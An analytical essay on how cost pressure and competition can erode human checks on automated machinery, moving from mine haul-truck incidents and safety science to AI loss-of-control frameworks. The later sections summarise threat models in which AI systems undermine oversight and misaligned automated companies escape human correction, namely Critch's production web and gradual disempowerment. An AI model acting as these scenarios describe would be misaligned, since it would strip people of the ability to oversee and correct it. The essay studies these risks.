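# How cost pressure can remove human control from automated machinery without anyone intending it

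## Human checks on machines, and what losing control means

Automated machinery does its work without a person directing each movement, but very little of it works alone. People drive it, watch it, inspect it, confirm its settings and switch it off. Each of them is a human check if their job lets them notice a machine's error and then correct or stop the machine. These people cost money, so a firm that has automated a job to save labour has a reason to ask whether the work still needs each person who remains. When the firm considers them one at a time, the answer will sometimes be no. Removing enough people this way might leave machinery that nobody can steer, although nobody intended that. The better-known fear is that a saboteur, or an AI system pursuing aims its makers never gave it, will take control.

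### The people around a driverless truck

Driverless haul trucks carry ore and waste rock around open-pit mines. They are a convenient example because they are easy to picture and a regulator has published accounts of what went wrong with them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) puts the number in operation in 2022 at 1,070, including 706 in Australia. The cab is normally empty, and the truck follows a route assigned by a central control system and brakes when its sensors detect something in the way.

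The people who come closest to running an autonomous haul truck work in a control room. Equipment World's *How Komatsu’s autonomous haul trucks work* describes typically two operators, who watch several displays and talk often with staff in the pit. They can send a truck down another road or to another excavator, but they can react only to information that reaches the room. A study in the mining collection *Track 8* found that operators of automated loaders relied on visual alarms and could not hear the machine or feel it vibrate. They filled the gaps by talking to colleagues and supervisors, especially at shift handovers, which varied in quality.

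Some failures happen too quickly for human checks to help. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a truck that lost its grip at 47 km/h on an overwatered ramp. It stopped nine seconds later, four seconds after emergency braking began.

Taking over by hand requires somebody in the cab. A "check driver" sometimes rides along to calibrate the truck and can switch it to manual at once, but in 2014 one apparently did so by accident, and 15 seconds later the truck climbed the bank of earth beside the road. Otherwise, somebody has to drive out to the truck and climb aboard. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from WorkSafe WA, Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, describes two operators who went to recover two trucks that had stopped after a communications trailer failed. The trucks had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, but staff believed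 that the trucks themselves had lost theirs. When somebody deactivated the last of those vehicles, the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other got out of the way. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but neither operator had noticed them.

That near miss also shows the weak point of remote help. Driverless cars on public roads have remote assistants, who respond to requests from the vehicle but usually do not drive it. The closest equivalent in a mine is diagnosing a stopped truck from a screen, and a wrong diagnosis can endanger someone on the ground within seconds.

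Other checks take place before anything moves. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to verify the survey data behind their plans and suggests independent audits. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night when such a check was missing. A control-room operator directed a truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but that nobody had signposted or marked on the ground. A water cart with a driver in it was coming the other way. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, could not stop in time, and the driver suffered minor injuries. A second person comparing the new route with the actual road could have caught the discrepancy in advance, with far more time than the few seconds the driver had to react.

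The slowest checks have the most authority. Under the code, shift supervisors report equipment failures and departures from approved limits, and refer anything the site rules do not cover to management. A state inspector, who works from records and visits over days or weeks, can issue a notice ordering improvements or prohibiting the work. Managers can isolate part of the pit or shut down the whole fleet. They also decide how many people to employ in the other roles. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum says that automating a mine is a commercial decision, made for expected gains in productivity, efficiency and safety.

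### What control consists of

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that people who write about losing control of AI seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "setting and getting" goals for short. The goal must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody controls the sunrise, and luck does not count, so nobody controls a lottery win. Whoever sets the goal then needs four things:

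- the ability to set goals and to change them when they fail or stop making sense;
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which repeats as conditions change;
- enough capacity to meet whatever disturbs the work, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety in 1956 (a heater that copes with a mild winter but not a blizzard lacks it);
- subordinate people and machines whose own goals are sufficiently aligned with the main one.

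Different items on this list fail depending on which people are removed from the haul truck's operation. Without a driver in the cab, or somebody else checking the road surface, the loop loses part of its sensing. Ten of the 53 incident summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed involved trucks losing traction on wet roads, and on the overwatered ramp, engineers found that the truck had operated as designed. Without the person who compares the map with the ground, people in the control room make decisions using an outdated map. Without a recovery crew, there is no way to intervene when a truck stops and cannot restart.

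Cutting the control room from two operators to one leaves the loop complete, but one person cannot cope when a network fault stops a dozen trucks together. Capacity is easy to cut because one operator is enough on most nights. If the company removes the supervisor who reports departures from approved limits, the shift's remaining targets may all concern tonnes moved, and the crew's goals drift away from the company's goal of moving ore without hurting anyone. If nobody on site has the authority or the knowledge to halt the trucks and move the ore some other way, the company can no longer change its goals.

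Replacing a person with a machine does not automatically lead to a loss of control. The machine can take over the person's function, sometimes with better results, and the Western Australian code advises designs that shut down to a safe condition when a part fails. Chin and colleagues also stress that an organisation can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. They define control as a function f(g, s), which is "yes" when the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably reach it. An organisation controls a goal if f(g, s) is "yes" for some system available to it. A mine may well control this week's tonnage but not whether trucks stay away from people. Managers who measure tonnage every hour and near misses once a quarter will learn that they control tonnage long before they learn that they are failing to keep trucks away from people.

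### When control counts as lost

Engineers already use "loss of control" for many things. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the term applied to missing radioactive material, a car veering off its driver's intended path and an aircraft leaving its flight path. A haul truck that skids for nine seconds is out of control in this weaker sense.

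Writers on AI usually mean something more serious by "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for cases where general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A footnote distinguishes active loss, in which AI systems use their capabilities to undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which broad adoption leads people to rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that their own control weakens. The report's section on loss of control examines only the active kind, though it mentions that firms deploying AI may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to build.

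Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the same definition but covers both kinds, under other names. In adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally works against human control. Accidental loss has systemic causes. People may depend on AI until they lose the skills to manage without it or cannot agree to switch it off, or many systems may interact faster than anyone can follow. Gruetzemacher argues that the two kinds need different remedies. An adversary adapts, so the response has to escalate, whereas an accidental spiral ends when somebody breaks the connections that feed it. Circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically at a preset limit, should therefore be enough for accidental loss. This reasoning suits runaway interactions between machines, but it suits overdependence, Gruetzemacher's own first example, much less well, because halting a system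 does not restore lost skills.

The distinctions between passive and active loss of control, and between accidental and adversarial loss, concern AI, but cost pressure can act on any machinery. The more general term "structural loss of control" covers loss that results from incentives and the combined effect of many ordinary decisions, without any person or machine aiming for it. Intent-driven loss occurs when an attacker or an AI system acts to take or escape control. Most passive and accidental loss is structural, and most active and adversarial loss is intent-driven.

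Stix and colleagues classify loss of control by damage instead of cause. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of lost control, and kept the 12 concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. From these they derived three degrees of severity. A deviation, which they do not count as loss of control, causes some harm and is easy to contain. Bounded loss causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss is permanent and total, as in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, the threshold for national-level events in a 2011 United States government risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. They classed eight of the 12 scenarios as bounded loss and four as strict loss.

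Suppose a mine has cut its staff until nobody left can reroute the trucks, dispatch them by hand or run the pit without them, though ore still reaches the crusher every day. On Chin and colleagues' account, the company has already lost some control, because it still achieves its old goal but cannot set a new one. Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes the case because software for haul trucks is not general-purpose AI. If a general-purpose system ran the trucks, the case would count as passive loss of control, which their section does not cover. Gruetzemacher would recognise this kind of loss but reserves the framework for catastrophes, which would exclude a loss limited to one mine.

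Stix and colleagues' method barely captures this case. They place human disempowerment outside their scope, and a mine that delivers its ore has caused no damage whose cost they could estimate. They plot severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they use the same estimate of economic cost for both. Their chart therefore cannot show a state that does little harm today but would be very hard to reverse. Gradual cuts to staff would produce such a state.

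The core of Bengio and colleagues' definition applies to machinery in general if we drop the restriction to general-purpose AI. Control is lost when a system runs outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. By that standard, the imaginary mine is a borderline case. If managers can stop the trucks and hire drivers within a month, they have an expensive problem but have not lost control. An off switch gives little control if people depend on the system's output hour by hour and nobody dares to use the switch. Stopping a mine means lost ore, but stopping a power grid can cut off life-support equipment, as Gruetzemacher points out.

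### One machine, one industry, one society

Arguments about lost control often shift between three scales. With one machine, the loss tends to be quick and visible, and a replacement is available. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company that loses one truck sends another. They also show how small losses can add up past a limit. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five.

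A single mine that dismisses its drivers can assume that it could hire others if the automated system failed. If every mine does the same, there may be nobody left to hire, even though no single firm's decision caused the shortage. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a creeping problem because it can be hard to say when it happened. That description seems especially apt for a whole industry, where the last experienced dispatcher can retire without anyone noticing that the skill is gone. For a whole society to become this dependent, many industries and public bodies would have to become dependent together. Writers who expect this call it gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over the work that institutions needed people for.

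Evidence about human control at one scale reveals little about control at another. The water-cart collision, for example, doesn't show whether Australian mining could go back to human drivers. Accidents could also fall every year even as people lose the ability to manage without the system.

People disagree about how seriously to take structural loss of control. Some think cost pressure inside a single firm is enough to cause it, because each small cut looks safe compared with the last. Writers on gradual disempowerment add that competition can spread the loss through a whole economy, since a firm that keeps its staff has higher costs than rivals that don't. Others think a lasting loss of control requires someone or something that wants it, because ordinary organisations notice and fix their mistakes. Many engineers reply that people cause a large share of accidents, so removing them usually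 makes the machine safer.

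## The view that cost pressure inside a firm is enough

Several of the best-known researchers in safety science, the study of how hazardous work goes wrong, think that ordinary cost-cutting can lead a well-meaning organisation to disaster. They studied ships, chemical plants, airliners and the Space Shuttle, mostly before people began writing about losing control of AI. They repeatedly found that years of small savings, which had seemed sensible to the people who made them, had contributed to large accidents. If they are right, a firm could lose the people who check its machines in the same way, without making any decision that looked reckless at the time.

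### Work that moves towards the edge

The standard version of the argument comes from Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, who drew on decades of research at Risø, a Danish national laboratory. He starts from the freedom that every job leaves. Instructions cannot settle every detail, because whoever writes them cannot know what else will be going on that day. Civil servants who want to disrupt an office can do it by following the rules to the letter. People therefore choose how to do their work, within three boundaries:

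- economic failure, beyond which the firm cannot pay its way;
- unacceptable workload, beyond which the staff cannot or will not keep up;
- unacceptable performance, beyond which the work is unsafe.

Within these limits, daily practice varies as people try things and conditions change. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures give the movement a direction. Managers want lower costs, which moves the work away from economic failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Over time, both pressures move the work to the unsafe boundary. If somebody then crosses it and cannot go back, an accident may result.

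Safety campaigns push against cost pressure, but Rasmussen expects them to work only while someone keeps them up. A wider safety margin may not last either, because people tend to use it up. He cites research on drivers whose behaviour offset the benefit of anti-lock brakes. Cook and Rasmussen (2005) applied the same model to patient safety in *Going Solid*. They represent an organisation's current practice as an operating point that is always moving, and call the organisation stable if the movements are small.

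People could stop short of the unsafe boundary if they could see it. The other two are easy to see, since accounts show losses and overworked staff complain. Rasmussen argues that the unsafe one stays hidden because dangerous plants have several layers of protection, so no accident follows when a single layer lapses. Suppose two inspectors check the same weld. One starts to hurry because the other will look at it anyway, and later a manager halves the second inspector's hours because the first has never missed anything. Each choice is safe only if the other person has not made a similar one, and neither of them can see the whole arrangement. Rasmussen concludes that where cost pressure dominates, such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time".

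He also thinks this makes the search for a root cause misleading. Once enough layers have gone, a normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set off the accident, and if that person had been more careful, something else would have set it off later.

Human checks are probably more exposed to this process than most other defences. A relief valve costs little once installed, but an operator draws a salary every month and on most days produces no benefit that would show up in the accounts.

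### How a departure becomes normal

Rasmussen's model describes where the work goes, but is less useful for explaining how intelligent people talk themselves into each step. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found an answer while studying the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she took up the case as a likely example of misconduct, with managers at the US space agency NASA breaking safety rules to keep to a schedule. She checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's own documents and found that all three complied with the rules. She concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

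She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from expected performance. After some flights, engineers found damage to the O-rings, rubber-like seals in the joints of the booster rockets. They treated the damage as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical limit on the damage they would accept, and it became a precedent after a safe flight. They repeated this sequence launch after launch, accepting more damage over time.

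The warnings were hard to interpret at the time. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, so a repair seemed to have worked. Some damage had unusual causes that nobody expected to recur. Later, damage became so common that it seemed normal for the machine.

Money was a factor, although NASA is a public agency that makes no profit. Congress and the White House had cut its budget, and it had to launch often to keep its funding. Vaughan calls the resulting habits of mind a "culture of production", in which engineers and managers regarded trading safety against cost and schedule as part of the job. One booster manager told her he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, but eroded seals in the joints had no serious economic consequences.

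NASA formally had many human checks, including a four-tier launch review. At the lowest tier, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the time a risk reached the top tier, its presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the contradictory data. An organisation can therefore lose a check even when everyone involved keeps their job and still attends the meetings.

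Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* calls the wider pattern "drift into failure". Under pressure from scarcity and competition, an organisation moves slowly towards the limits of safe operation through steps that each make sense to the people taking them. Dekker stresses that a firm learns almost at once how much time or money a change has saved, but can't easily measure how much safety it has given up. If nothing goes wrong, the change looks safe, and the new practice becomes the starting point for the next change. His main example is an airliner part that the manufacturer wanted greased every 300 to 350 flight hours. Over three decades, the interval grew in several steps to about 2,550 hours, before a fatal crash in 2000.

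Drift also changes what people report. Skipping a check that is due every 2,500 hours is an incident, but once the official interval has grown to 9,550 hours, the same gap is routine, and even honest staff with a good reporting system won't report it. Outside supervision may not help much either. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker, 2013) lists the protective structure around an operation, including its boards, committees and regulators, as one of five features of drift, because their approval can make a weak signal look settled. The other four are scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, and technology that is less predictable than managers believe.

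### Controls that decay

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Her own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats a hazardous operation as a control system in which people, machines and institutions have to keep the operation within limits called safety constraints. In this model, accidents happen when they stop enforcing those limits, even if no component has broken.

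Controls weaken because the operation changes around them. For example, a procedure written for three operators stays in force when there are only two, or a supervisor keeps trusting an alarm that technicians have since adjusted. Without anyone deciding to make the operation dangerous, separate adaptations bring it to a state where almost any small error can cause a major loss. In STAMP, this drift toward danger is predictable, so designers can guard against it and operators can watch for its symptoms.

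In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use the model to trace how people could lose control of systems that contain AI, including through gradual degradation of the controls. They set aside alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the right aims. In their analysis, an AI system can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a hazard if the controls around it are inadequate.

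Charles Perrow's 1984 theory of normal accidents is easily confused with this view, but Perrow blamed complexity. He thought some accidents were unavoidable, however well people ran the system, where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A generous staffing budget would not prevent these accidents on Perrow's account, but it might on Rasmussen's if the pressure to cut the budget again also eased.

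### One post in a control room

An example with invented numbers illustrates the economic core of the argument. An automated chemical plant stands next to a town. An extra operator post in its control room costs $400,000 a year because several people share it across the shifts. The chance of a major accident each year is 1 in 2,000 with the post filled and 1 in 500 without it. An accident would do $1 billion of harm, but the firm would bear only $200 million of that. The remaining $800 million is an external cost, which falls on the town and its residents.

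| Expected yearly cost | With the post | Without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident harm, everyone | $500,000 | $2,000,000 | +$1,500,000 |
| Accident harm, firm's part | $100,000 | $400,000 | +$300,000 |
| Wages for the post | $400,000 | $0 | −$400,000 |
| Firm's part plus wages | $500,000 | $400,000 | −$100,000 |
| All harm plus wages | $900,000 | $2,000,000 | +$1,100,000 |

The firm cuts the operator's post because it is $100,000 a year better off without the operator, even though everyone taken together is $1.1 million a year worse off. A careful manager who knows every figure in the table, and whose duty is to the shareholders, would make the same choice.

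### Why quiet years teach so little

If the firm has underestimated the danger, experience is unlikely to correct the mistake. With the post, the plant's chance of getting through ten years without a major accident is 0.9995 to the tenth power, or about 99.5%. Without it, the chance is about 98.0%. Removing the post quadruples the danger, but the plant's managers will almost certainly see a decade without a major accident either way.

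Suppose that when the managers made the cut, they thought it equally likely that the operator made no difference and that removing the post had raised the risk of an accident to 1 in 500 a year. After ten years without an accident, their belief in the higher risk should fall only from 50% to about 49.6%. They would need roughly 2,000 years without an accident to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the cut was harmless. Real managers are unlikely to reason like this. Ten years without trouble feels like strong evidence, and whoever proposed the cut will probably present it that way.

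If the same cut had instead raised minor injuries from five a year to twenty, the site's managers would know within months. Rasmussen sorts hazards by how frequent and severe their accidents are. Where accidents are small and frequent, a firm can measure its safety directly by counting injuries. With rarer ones, such as air crashes and hotel fires, industries improve by studying the latest disaster. For the rarest and worst, as in nuclear power, the acceptable interval between accidents is so long that past accidents cannot guide the design, and engineers have to rely on calculated predictions.

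Those predictions assume a certain number of people on duty and a certain standard of maintenance for each layer of protection. Rasmussen complained that, in recent large accidents, cost pressure had taken plants outside the conditions their safety analyses assumed. If a firm cuts a post without redoing the calculation, the risk on file will still be 1 in 2,000, a figure calculated with the post filled.

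Evidence can accumulate faster across several plants than at one. In ten years, 200 plants like the invented one would have about one major accident if they all kept the post and about four if they had all cut it. Even then, the evidence would come from four disasters, and somebody would have to collect the staffing records that connect them.

### The ratchet

In the example, the external cost explains one bad cut, but it doesn't by itself explain why the firm would keep cutting. Suppose a second post costs the same, and removing it would quadruple the danger again, from 1 in 500 to 1 in 125. Removing it would save the firm $400,000 a year but raise its own expected loss by $1.2 million a year. A firm that knew this would keep the second post, though from the town's point of view it would already have cut too much.

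External costs take the firm over the boundary, and it will keep cutting if its managers misread the quiet decade. Managers who take ten clean years as proof that the first operator was unnecessary will think the plant still runs at a risk of 1 in 2,000. Even if they accept that the second cut would quadruple the risk, they will start from the wrong figure and calculate an extra loss of $300,000, the same as last time, so the saving will again look larger. After the second cut, the chance of another quiet decade is still about 92%, so they could easily make the same mistake again.

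Each cut also makes the next one easier to propose and harder to resist. Restoring the post would certainly cost $400,000 a year, for a benefit that nobody would see. The people best placed to object may have held the post that the firm cut.

The *Challenger* accident in 1986 reversed NASA's drift toward weaker safety oversight, but only for a while. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how the agency added safety staff after the accident and then, as its budget shrank, cut them again and passed more safety work to contractors. A run of safe flights strengthened the belief that the shuttle was an ordinary working vehicle, which made the cuts seem legitimate. Analysis of long-term trends, one of the improvements made after 1986, deteriorated. The conditions that had produced the drift remained, and in 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*.

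Competitors can also push a firm to remove human control. If a rival has already cut the post and lowered its prices, the plant beside the town earns less, and the boundary of economic failure in Rasmussen's diagram moves closer. A saving of $400,000 may then decide whether the firm survives the year, and a firm that expects to go bankrupt within the year has little reason to pay for protection against a 1-in-500 event. The rival has very probably had no accident since its cut, and managers there and at other firms can take this as a sign that the cut was safe.

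### What the argument needs

The reasoning can be put in one line. Let *c* be the yearly saving from a cut, *d* the increase in the yearly chance of an accident, *F* the harm that the firm would bear and *H* the harm to everyone. A cut pays for the firm but harms society when

*d* × *F* < *c* < *d* × *H*.

If the firm bears all the harm, *F* equals *H* and no cut can satisfy both halves. With the invented figures, the firm would keep the operator if it expected to bear more than about $267 million of the $1 billion, so its decision depends heavily on how much courts and insurers make it pay.

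Bearing the full cost would not protect a firm that misjudged *d*. If the plant's owner had to pay the whole $1 billion but believed that the cut would raise the risk to only 1 in 1,200, it would estimate the extra loss at about $333,000 a year and still cut the post. The true figure is 1 in 500, so underestimating the risk by a factor of about two and a half is enough to produce the wrong decision. Errors of that size seem easy to make, because a decade without an accident reveals little about the risk.

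The argument therefore holds only where outsiders bear some of the harm or the firm misjudges the risk. In much everyday automation, the firm bears the harm itself and can measure it. A warehouse operator whose robots keep crushing its stock will notice and pay someone to watch them, as will a mine operator whose driverless trucks often break down or block the road. Rasmussen's migration should be weakest in such cases and strongest for rare, large harms to outsiders.

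Many cuts also legitimately pass the test. If removing the operator raised the chance of an accident only from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,800, the extra harm to everyone would come to about $56,000 a year, and paying $400,000 to prevent it would not be worthwhile. Some old norms were too cautious, and the people who relaxed them were right, though safety scientists sometimes write as though every departure from an old norm compromised safety.

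This argument also falls short of showing loss of control in the stronger, lasting sense. Rasmussen uses the term in the weaker engineering sense, for a physical process that escapes its operators. For the loss to last, the cuts must also remove what the firm would need to restore control, such as the skill of running the plant by hand or the memory of why the post existed. Vaughan's account gives some evidence of this, since NASA's own safety staff lost skills as well as numbers as the agency moved oversight to contractors. But NASA still had enough engineers to ground the fleet and rework it twice. Cost pressure inside a single organisation looks sufficient to remove checks and cause disasters, but the case that it can make the loss of control permanent is much weaker.

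### The hindsight objection

Critics of the idea of drift complain that people see it only after something has gone wrong. In his blog post *fallibility realised is not drift into failure* (2025), Robert Long attacks a paper that explains the 2010 Pike River coal mine disaster as organisational drift. He argues that the paper accepts Dekker's idea without question and then arranges the event to fit it. Any organisation with a long past has relaxed some rules, so an investigator who looks for small steps towards the accident will find them.

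The safety scientists partly concede this. Dekker grants that a slide into disaster is easy to depict in retrospect and says that drift does not make failure inevitable. Vaughan warns that hindsight after the loss of *Columbia* draws attention to what went wrong and hides the mistakes that NASA's reforms had prevented. Her own evidence shows how serious the problem is. NASA's engineers wrote "acceptable risk" on charts for components throughout the shuttle, and more than 700 parts shared the boosters' official rating for the consequences of failure, so someone reading those charts in 1984 could not have picked out the O-rings from the wording alone.

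One reply is that Vaughan, who wrote the best case study, set out to prove misconduct and dropped the idea because documents written before the accident contradicted it. She then followed the booster decisions forward from 1977, using what the engineers knew at each point. A reader who didn't know about the accident could still see in the record that the engineers gradually came to accept damage. This answers the charge that drift is only a label. It doesn't show how many organisations have drifted just as far without harm, because researchers rarely spend years in the archives of companies that had no accident.

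The cost argument may rest on poor estimates, but it is less vulnerable to hindsight because it can be made before an accident. Anyone who can estimate the figures in the table can see that the firm has a reason to cut the post and that a decade without accidents will not lead the firm to reconsider.

A better reply still would be to measure drift as it happens. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) proposes a way to do this for software services and lists the difficulties. Many useful signals, such as how a team divides its effort, are shares of a total, so one share can rise only if another falls. Ordinary anomaly detection can then mistake a harmless trade-off for growing risk. Software also changes so quickly that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it was meant to predict occurs.

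Staffing and inspection should be easier to follow, because both change slowly and leave records. At the airline in Dekker's example, nobody required technicians to keep the wear measurements they took, and the manufacturer had not asked for them. A firm that kept such measurements over time, along with the original reason for each staff post and inspection interval, could see how far it had drifted from its original practice before anyone was hurt. Researchers who collected the same records from many firms, including those that never have an accident, could find out how often drift leads to an accident.

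## The view that competition can spread the loss to a whole economy

A single firm that has automated too far can usually recover by hiring. Some AI researchers think competition could prevent a whole economy from recovering this way, because the suppliers, customers and officials who might have objected would have automated their own work too. But this argument depends on several claims about markets, governments and AI that aren't needed to explain the case of a single firm.

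### Risk without a culprit

Analysts used to divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. They suggested that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. In many such situations, the danger would stay about the same even if any one person behaved differently.

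Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. On one reading of the evidence, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the First World War, although nobody misused the trains and they ran as intended. A more recent example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that a car that braked too readily would look worse than competitors' cars. This case is doubtful by their own test, since one manager who insisted on keeping the brake might have prevented the death. But the pressure would have remained, and another team might have given in to it.

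*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how a whole society could lose its direction this way. Machine learning works best on goals that somebody can measure soon after acting, so it will help police reduce reported crime more than it helps them prevent crime. Organisations already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen this bias. People would correct the worst distortions for a while. Eventually the system would become too complicated to correct without more machine learning, which would need a measurable goal of its own. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a time. A state that slowed its adoption of AI would fall behind economically and militarily.

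### The production web

Christiano says little about how one company's choices would bind the next. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells that part as a story. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that keeps going whoever carries out its steps, like a group walking to a restaurant: if one person wanders off, the rest carry on, and it hardly matters who is in front. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as structural risk. Critch's story starts in the office and reaches the factory later:

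1. Software firms sell tools that study a company's cash flow, workflows and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the tools can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human decision-makers fall behind, so most of the others automate too.
3. The most automated companies close deals fastest and trade more and more with each other. Suppliers of materials, builders, property companies and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate without any human-run company.
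4. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management tools. Within a few years, nearly all the human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
5. Human-run banks are too slow for these companies, which switch to digital currencies. Auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely keeping them content. Courts offer little help, because goods are cheap and plentiful and competition law asks mainly whether consumers are worse off.
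7. When people finally agree that the companies are pursuing something else, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies go on to use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

A board with full legal power over a company may still be unable to redirect it unless its competitors change too. Suppose the directors of an automated steel mill want a person to approve every large order again. Their suppliers' software makes offers that expire in seconds, and their customers' software buys from whichever mill answers first. The directors can impose the rule that afternoon, but the mill will lose most of its orders until its rivals do the same, so the only control they have left is the power to take the mill out of the market.

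Critch retells the story twice with the same ending, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating instead of being left behind. In the banking version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Critch concludes that fixing or closing one AI system or company may not be enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure.

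The retellings show that the order of events hardly matters, but they don't make the ending likely, because they all depend on the same strong assumptions. Regulators never catch up, robots can build whatever the companies need, and the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, tuned for productivity. Software that did what shareholders wanted would presumably not destroy their drinking water, so the production web requires some misaligned AI as well as competition. In a 2024 essay, Critch estimated a roughly 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, but this is a personal judgement that doesn't follow from the story.

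### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

The fullest version of the argument comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They rely less on a particular story and more on a general claim about why institutions treat people tolerably well. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

1. **Institutions serve people partly because they need them.** Voters and consumers apply pressure deliberately, but economies also need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In the United States, wages have taken around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it.
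2. **Machines can remove that need.** Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other work. AI might do nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that people would otherwise have moved into.
3. **Competition punishes those who hold back.** A firm with strict human oversight decides more slowly than its rivals, and a state faces the same problem in defence. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so human ability can decline before the machines are ready.
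4. **Economy, state and culture reinforce one another.** Companies can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A government that shares out AI profits protects people's incomes, but it also makes them dependent on the government.

If all four hold, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well but have little say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy is still growing.

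Only some of this concerns physical production. Firms that replace people in mines, farms and power stations need robots and maintenance as well as software, and they compete partly on production costs. The claims about law, voting, taxation and culture do not depend on automating physical work. A parliament could leave the drafting of its laws to software while every truck in the country still had a human driver, and a country could automate all its factories but keep its courts and police in human hands. Evidence from haul trucks therefore has little bearing on the political half of the argument. But the worst outcomes do depend on physical production, because machines that cannot run their own power supply still need people. The AI researcher known as Davidad, whom the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expected an irrecoverable loss of control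 within one to five years but extinction only after 10 to 20, because robotics is difficult.

The best real-world evidence for the first premise is rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues say these states depend less on their people and are freer to ignore them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) goes further and states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little political say. Those two countries look more like cases of relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's dependence on its taxpayers cannot be the only thing that keeps it responsive. Norway's history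 does fit the position paper's advice to pass a tax on AI use early, while governments still have reason to care about voters.

### Owners, voters and buyers

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, doubts that humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI systems that check and balance one another, and sees no real argument that the systems would collude against humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't depend on collusion. Nobody steered the old economy either, but it had to satisfy people because it couldn't run without them. He argues that owners who let their AI systems act freely will beat owners who insist on approving each decision, until ownership means little in practice. Cowen is right that control never required a single person in charge. Chin and colleagues similarly argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without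 directly controlling AI systems, but someone still has to show which institutions would make that possible.

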